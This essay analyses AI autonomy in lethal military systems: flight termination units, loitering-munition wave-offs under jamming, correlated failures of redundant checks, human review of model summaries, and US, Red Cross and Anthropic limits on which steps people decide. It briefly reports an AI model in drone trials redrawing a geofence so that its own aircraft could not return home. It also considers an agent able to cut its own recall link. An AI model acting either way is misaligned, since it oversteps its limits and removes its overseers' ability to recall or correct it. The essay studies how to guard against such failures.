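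An autonomous flight termination unit repeatedly estimates the rocket's position and speed and checks them against rules. *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics* explains that the user sets these rules before the flight. A typical rule concerns where the wreckage would land if the engines stopped now. For example, suppose a rocket 10 kilometres up has drifted into level flight towards a town at 300 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, the wreckage would fall for 45 seconds and land about 13.6 kilometres ahead. If the protected area begins 14 kilometres ahead, there is still time to end the flight safely. After 2.5 more seconds of flight, the wreckage would land inside the protected area.

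Acting and waiting are both final here, and a human check would use up the time in which acting is useful. It also helps that engineers can build the unit from parts that fail in different ways. An inertial sensor calculates position from the rocket's own movements, so it needs no outside signal, but its errors grow over time. Tech Briefs describes a system that uses satellite positions to limit this growth and keeps working if one sensor or computer fails. In a test flight in April 2006, NASA used two satellite receivers and two independently programmed processors, each with its own set of rules.

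The Range Commanders Council's standard for flight termination systems requires 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 2,995 consecutive successes, so the standard instead accepts compliance with its design and testing requirements. No single fault may disable the system. If a single fault could destroy the rocket needlessly but would endanger nobody, the rocket's operator may formally accept it as a risk to the mission.

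Fuze designers worry more about a system acting when it shouldn't than failing to act when it should. Designers of flight termination systems have the opposite priority, so the two groups combine redundant units differently. Suppose each unit fails to act when it should 1% of the time and acts when it shouldn't 0.1% of the time, independently of the other. If either unit can trigger the action alone, the system fails to act 0.01% of the time, but the rate of wrong actions doubles to about 0.2%. If both must act, the rate of wrong actions falls to one in a million, but the system fails to act about 2% of the time. Flight termination calls for letting either unit act alone, while weapon release usually calls for requiring both, because a missed strike does less harm than a wrong one.

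The termination unit has much less freedom than a model in an agent loop. It checks only whether the rocket has broken a rule, and it can take only one action. People write and review the rules before launch, and nothing the unit observes during the flight can change them. A language model chooses among many actions and revises its plan as it goes. In the drone trials, one model drew a new geofence that stopped its own aircraft from returning home. The unit uses geometry to determine whether the wreckage would land beyond a line, whereas deciding whether a vehicle is a legitimate target requires interpreting what the camera shows.

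Fixed rules and several sensors are not enough by themselves. The Mars Polar Lander had both, but its leg movement could produce the same false signal in any of its three landing sensors. Similarly, if someone enters the wrong boundary into a termination unit before launch, every processor that uses that boundary will make the same mistake.

The council's rules also cover drones on its ranges. A remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot needs a termination system that is independent of its normal controls and overrides them. Like the radio switch on the research quadcopters, this system stops the aircraft from flying, so the range has to clear the area where it might fall.

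### Wave-off and the last seconds of flight

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives at the target and explodes. Manufacturers advertise that the operator of most models approves each strike, watches the approach through a camera and can call off the attack. Some models can attack again after being called off.

A wave-off moves the commitment point from the start of the attack to shortly before impact. Suppose a munition begins its dive one kilometre from the target at 40 metres per second, so that it will hit after 25 seconds. Sending a picture to the operator, reacting to it and sending back a command takes two seconds in total, and the munition needs another two seconds to pull out. The operator can therefore act on anything the camera shows up to four seconds before impact. That is 21 seconds longer than with an unguided bomb, and the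 last usable picture comes from 160 metres away instead of a kilometre. The closer view might reveal children beside a truck, but it would not reveal that an unmarked truck belongs to an aid organisation.

All this depends on the radio link. If a jammer or a hill cuts the link when the munition is 300 metres up, impact is still 10.6 seconds away. The last command must arrive before the cut, and it is based on an image up to two seconds older, so the usable part of the dive shrinks from 21 seconds to about 12. Losing the link at 50 metres makes no difference in this example, because by then the munition can no longer pull out of the dive. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* notes that a drone can guide itself to its target after its dive has taken it too low for radio control.

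Brian Young, a vice-president of AeroVironment, the American maker of Switchblade munitions, told Warrior Maven that the company was modifying its data links because of jamming in Ukraine. On its product page, *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, AeroVironment claims that operators of the newer model keep control despite jamming, and it advertises onboard target recognition. Even if the link is as good as the company says, a designer has to decide what the munition should do when the link fails.

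If the munition breaks off when its link fails, an enemy can defeat it by jamming. If it continues, jamming moves the commitment point earlier, perhaps without the operator knowing. In the earlier example, where a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, continuing is better only if the chance of a wrong target is below about 4.8% (1/21) when the link fails. The Range Commanders Council requires an autonomously piloted vehicle on a test range to stay within the evacuated area if it loses its termination link. That rule suits test ranges, where nobody is trying to jam the signal, but a military is unlikely to adopt it unchanged for combat.

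After a successful wave-off, the munition is still flying with a live warhead and a limited battery. It needs somewhere to go, and its fuze must not stay dangerous indefinitely. Janow's draft required electrically fired fuzes to drain their firing energy after a failure or at the end of their operating life.

### Two gates are sometimes only one

Suppose two gates before a release each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, they both miss an error 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But suppose both compare the drone's position with the target's, and both get the drone's position from the same satellite receiver. If the receiver is wrong by 500 metres, the first gate may pass a release over the wrong field, and the second will pass it for the same reason. If all their misses arise this way, the two gates together still miss 10% of errors.

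The general formula is

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses when the first has missed.

The second factor matters most, and testing the second gate alone does not measure it. Many pairs of gates fall between the two extremes. In the next table, each gate misses 10% of errors, and some of these misses have a cause that makes every gate miss the same error.

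| Share of each gate's misses with a common cause | Missed by two gates | Missed by three gates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If a common cause is behind only a tenth of the misses, three gates are about eleven times as likely to all miss as three independent ones. Adding more gates of the same kind can't bring that chance below 1%, but removing the common cause can. Janow's draft required at least two separate logic devices to control arming in fuzes without a physical barrier between their explosives. On a drone, one gate could use the satellite position while the other compares the camera picture with a landmark. Two gates can do better than independent ones if the designer chooses the second to catch what the first tends to miss.

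Independent gates also reject more correct targets. If each gate rejects 5% of correct targets, two independent gates together reject 9.75%, compared with 5% for two gates that always give the same result.

A model that checks its own plan is close to the bottom row of the table for any error in its record. If the record wrongly describes the farm vehicle as a military truck, the model will find a plan to attack it consistent with the record. The check can still catch errors that arose after the identification, such as a wrong altitude or a command in the wrong order. A second model removes some common causes, such as a weakness peculiar to the first model, but not the wrong description if both read the same record. To catch that error, the second model would have to examine the original pictures, and even then both models might misidentify the vehicle because they see it from the same angle.

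A person who sees only the model's summary has the same problem. If the summary describes a military truck with nobody nearby, even a careful person may find nothing wrong with it. Suppose the model misses 10% of wrong targets, and its summary gives no sign of the error in nine out of ten of those cases. Even if the person catches 90% of the errors that do show, the model and the person will both miss 9.1% of wrong targets (0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)). A person who examined independent evidence and missed 10% of errors would reduce this to 1%.

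Approving a summary is useful when the person has information that the model lacks, for example that friendly troops have just moved into the area. To judge the target, the person needs evidence that has not passed through the model, such as the original camera picture and a position from another source. Looking at the picture before reading the model's conclusion would also help, because the conclusion may influence what the person sees. How well people review agents in practice has to be measured separately, but even an excellent reviewer can't correct an error that the summary leaves out.

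## Which steps rules and their critics reserve for people

Safety standards cover how engineers should guard a final step, but governments, humanitarian organisations and at least one AI company have also tried to settle who may decide to take it. Some of their limits reserve irreversible actions for a person, and others reserve actions that may kill. A limit can also depend on whether a decision needs legal judgment. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

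These criteria apply to different steps of the twenty-step mission. Flying beyond the return range is irreversible, but it kills nobody and rarely raises a question under the law of war. Choosing the target requires legal judgment, although the agent can still choose another. Bombing an empty truck is irreversible and requires legal judgment, but it need not kill anyone.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on a directive the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version, U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), people must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. A 2018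 government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons, despite frequent news reports that it does.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon needs neither approval. If a person has selected the target, a missile may fly to it and explode without further human input. The directive therefore makes it easier to delegate the final strike than the choice of target, which can still be reversed.

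That makes sense if the aim is to protect legal judgment, because most of that judgment lies in choosing the target. But the facts can change after the choice. Suppose an operator selects a truck that stands alone, and the missile needs 90 seconds to reach it. If a bus stops beside the truck after 30 seconds, a strike that was lawful when the operator chose the target may no longer be lawful. Only a late check, such as a wave-off, would catch the change.

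The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, but whether an autonomous weapon needs the senior review depends partly on what it attacks. A weapon is exempt if an operator supervises it, it attacks only objects, and it defends an occupied base or a crewed vehicle against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but must now inform Congress.

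One clause requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a period, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or seek the operator's input before continuing. A jammed drone that can't keep to its limits would have to stop, because it can't contact the operator. Losing the link does not by itself put a drone outside its limits, so the clause would let a drone with the wrong target continue if it was inside its area and had time left.

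The directive also excludes unarmed platforms. If an agent on a reconnaissance drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and a gunner fires based on its report, the directive does not cover the drone, even though the agent's error became permanent when the gunner fired. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes addressing such gaps by treating the kill chain, the software-linked process that leads from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

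### An overdue revision

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due by 3 September, but no revised version appears to have become public by late November.

The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition fits an AI agent doing office work better than it fits an unguided bomb, because nobody can correct the bomb after release.

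Gallego (2026), an American senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order. He argued that the existing directive keeps weapons within geographic limits and allows for termination, and that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons stationed in or crossing their territory.

A Senate committee's draft defence act would write the main safeguards into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, the kind of record that accident reports lack. Its only absolute prohibition is on AI making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons get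 special treatment because of the scale of the harm rather than its irreversibility, since nobody can undo an ordinary explosion either. When Liang wrote, the draft still had to pass Congress, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

Military doctrine, by contrast, is moving toward reserving fewer steps for people. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter describes a future change from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which can be consistent with the chapter because the chapter concerns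 the future.

The change would reverse what happens when the person fails to act. If a person must start a strike, a distracted operator or a broken link prevents it, but if the AI starts the strike and a person only monitors it, the same failure lets it go ahead. For a final step, this difference can matter more than whether a human is formally in the loop.

### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

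The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would prohibit those that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The prohibition on targeting humans comes closest to a test of lethality, but it depends on what the weapon is meant to target, not on whether it kills people. A drone that attacks trucks on its own may kill every driver without falling under the prohibition. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, the operators had reportedly sent the drone to destroy propane tanks. If so, only the prohibition on unpredictable weapons or the restrictions on autonomous weapons that aren't prohibited could have covered the strike.

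The prohibition on unpredictable weapons protects people's ability to make legal judgments. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Without some idea of the effects, a commander can't judge whether the civilian harm would be proportionate. It is hard to say how much uncertainty is too much. A weapon that picks a lawful target 99 times in 100 has a predictable error rate over a long campaign, but nobody can predict which attacks will go wrong.

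States discuss these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons without settling whether it would be binding. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that their text covers human control before and during deployment. He objects that once jamming cuts off a drone, only the decisions made before launch still matter, and its operators may never have seen what it goes on to attack. He expects few prosecutions in such cases because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He also criticises the text for placing no responsibility on the companies that build the weapons.

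The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A compromise gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

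*Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine's position is compatible with its development of autonomous drones, since a treaty that also bound Russia would disadvantage Ukraine less than unilateral restraint. For now, the general law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifies which steps a person must take.

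### Limits set by a developer

AI companies can set limits through contracts. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology company.

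The Pentagon's condition depends on whether a use is lawful, and Anthropic's on how autonomous the weapon is. A fully autonomous drone strike on a tank might be lawful, and the Pentagon's condition would then allow it while Anthropic's would not. A limit on fully autonomous weapons would still let a company supply a model that proposes targets for a person to approve, even if that person approves them carelessly. Scout AI's demonstration shows how hard it is to say where full autonomy begins, since a commander approved the plan but may not have confirmed the target.

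The June memorandum leaves developers less room for such limits. Contracts must ensure that no company can block the use of, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

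Part of this rule can be defended on safety grounds. A supplier that switched off the model during a drone's final approach to land could cause an irreversible accident. A restriction that the developer built in and tested before delivery would not have this effect, because the military would know about it when planning the mission. A rule written only for safety could ban remote shutdowns in flight and still allow such restrictions.

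### The case for letting machines choose

British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". A side that checks its targets may fire second against an opponent that does not.

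Under the rule for when to delay, a less scrupulous enemy makes waiting more dangerous but doesn't make the machine any better at recognising targets. The official's argument is therefore strong when two sides are racing to hit each other, as when artillery crews try to destroy each other's guns, but weak for an attack on a fuel depot that will still be there in ten minutes.

Ukraine's case for autonomy starts with the danger to its drone operators. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, frontline units have 50–60% of their authorised strength, and wounded soldiers wait one to three days for evacuation. Fedorov, then the defence minister, said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". In the near term, Ukraine wants operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, and it ultimately wants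 full autonomy.

The near-term aim would protect operators while still letting them choose targets. Ukrainian ground robots have already held frontline positions for 45 days under remote control. The danger to operators is therefore a reason to have them work from a distance. Ukraine needs a further reason to adopt full autonomy, such as having too few operators to fly all its drones or control links that fail under jamming.

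Jamming is the harder problem, because a person can't approve anything once the link is lost. The drone can then return, continue towards the target a person selected, or search for a target of its own. Continuing towards a bridge that an operator has marked preserves most of the human judgment, because the target will still be a bridge when the drone arrives, while searching for a new target preserves very little. The Cipher Brief notes that most Ukrainian systems use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the last part of an attack, and not to select targets independently. Over short distances, operators can also guide a munition by wire, an old method that radio jamming doesn't affect.

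The best argument for letting a machine act without approval is defence against a mass attack. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. If twenty attack drones appeared two kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, they would arrive in 40 seconds, and a single operator approving every shot would have two seconds for each. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for each intercept could lead to more deaths than it prevented. As with flight termination, the machine performs one narrow task under rules that people set beforehand, and the consequences of failing to act are also irreversible.

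Directive 3000.09 already allows supervised defences of this kind, but a rule that humans must always choose targets would forbid them if officials applied it literally. Britain could therefore add an exception for incoming drones and missiles without allowing machines to choose targets on the ground, where soldiers and civilians may be close together.

Some supporters also claim that machines would make fewer mistakes. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automatic identification and engagement can help weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, note that fatigue and stress make drone pilots slower and more prone to error, and software has neither problem.

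Tests have to establish whether a particular program performs better than a tired pilot. Even if it does, a thousand drones running it may all mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, whereas other pilots may not repeat one pilot's mistake. Because strikes can't be undone, the harm grows until someone notices the pattern and grounds the fleet.

### What approval can deliver

Human approval is meant to catch errors, but whether it does depends partly on how many decisions people have to review. Avengers, a Ukrainian program that analyses drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate its targets, but The Cipher Brief suggests that exhausted analysts will probably end up approving recommendations they can't properly check. It says this has already happened in other conflicts, including Gaza, but gives no rate for any of them.

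Twelve thousand detections a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. A single analyst working 40 hours a week would have 12 seconds for each. If each check takes five minutes, checking them all would take 25 full-time analysts. An army can staff that, especially since many detections will never lead to a strike. Careful review is therefore possible at this volume, but an army that assigns only one or two people to it has in effect decided to do without it.

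Adding analysts doesn't give them more time to assess a moving target. If a vehicle will be under trees in 20 seconds, they have 20 seconds to assess it. The Cipher Brief reports that cheap drones and automatic identification have cut the time between spotting and attacking a target from days to minutes. A few minutes is enough to look at a picture, but perhaps not to find out from another source who owns the vehicle.

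It is hard to tell from the records whether analysts are really checking, because when nearly all proposed targets are right, careful and careless analysts both approve nearly all of them. If 97% of 12,000 weekly proposals are right, an analyst who approves every one without looking will be right 97% of the time and let through 360 wrong ones. An analyst who caught 30% of the errors would let through 252, and one who caught 90% would let through 36.

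A military could measure the difference by mixing known wrong targets in with the ones analysts review. If an analyst rejected 27 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate would be about 73% to 98%. The planted targets would have to resemble the program's real errors, because an analyst who spots an obvious tractor may still miss one that looks like a rocket launcher. People can start approving too quickly even without time pressure, as Sufi's batch review of tool labels suggests.

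Supervision after deployment also requires staff. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project in use. The Pentagon division that helps teach its responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of ten posts. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But a doctrine in which AI initiates and people monitor makes little sense unless someone has arranged the monitoring.

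A second purpose of approval is to make someone answerable. Zampaglione and colleagues describe the argument that a weapon can't sensibly bear responsibility, so using one without human control leaves a gap in accountability. A person's signature fills that gap even if the person never catches an error. This can be unfair, since an analyst with 12 seconds and a misleading summary would take the blame for a mistake that nobody could have seen in that time. It can also be dangerous, because commanders may believe the approval step stops errors when it only records who is responsible.

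The Cipher Brief proposes that militaries state, for each type of mission, where people take part, why, and what that arrangement sacrifices in speed or safety. It would reserve individual approval for slow, high-stakes decisions. Responsibility would then extend to the commander who decided how many targets an analyst must handle. This is more useful than a general promise to keep a human in the loop, because an army could meet that promise with a single analyst who has too many targets to review properly.

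### Who may decide each step

The table below applies these positions to an attack mission with an armed drone. None of them covers a mission step by step, so most entries are based on general wording. The officials who want to relax the British rule would give the machine more freedom to choose targets, and Ukraine's ultimate aim of full autonomy would extend to weapon releases and repeated attacks.

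Crossing a border is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. The drone can turn round, but by then the other state may have shot at it or closed its bases to the country that sent the drone. Arming is only partly a human decision. A person can decide whether to switch on the weapon circuit, but a modern fuze then arms itself when it senses the conditions of launch.

If an attack misses, the earlier approval of the target doesn't settle whether a second attack is lawful, because the scene may have changed. Rescuers may have arrived, or soldiers in a targeted truck may be wounded and unable to fight, in which case the law protects them.

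Disabling the means of recalling a vehicle affects every later step. The U.S. Department of Defense directive includes the principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. An agent that could cut its own link would defeat that principle. The Senate draft would also require a method of intervention or termination. Near Bakhmut, by contrast, people had reportedly accepted the loss of control before launch.

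The rules reserve steps for people based more on legal judgment and the type of target than on irreversibility. As a result, none of them requires a person to approve a flight beyond the range from which the vehicle can return, and a designer who wants that approval has to add it.

| Step | Final? | US directive of 2023 | Red Cross proposal | Anthropic's limit on its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
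| Plan a route | No | Machine may decide, within the commander's limits | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Change the route | No, while the drone can still return | Machine may decide within those limits; otherwise it must stop the engagement or ask | Not reserved if the weapon stays predictable | Not reserved |
| Fly beyond return range | Yes | Not reserved | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Cross a border | Possibly, because of the other state's response | Machine may decide only if the commander's area includes both sides | No separate rule | No separate rule |
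| Arm the weapon | Only if nobody can make it safe again | Machine may do it, under weapon safety standards | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Choose a target | No, until release | Machine may choose after senior review, or without it in supervised defence against objects | Machine may never target people; it may choose objects only if predictable and within restrictions | Not in a fully autonomous weapon |
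| Release the weapon | Yes | Machine may release at a target a person selected; otherwise as for choosing a target | As for choosing a target | Not in a fully autonomous weapon |
| Attack again after a miss | Yes | Machine may attack the same selected target within the original limits; a new target needs a new choice | As for choosing a target | Not in a fully autonomous weapon |
| Disable the means of recall | Yes, if nobody can restore it | Machine should not, under the principle on deactivation | Not if this makes the weapon unpredictable | Unclear |
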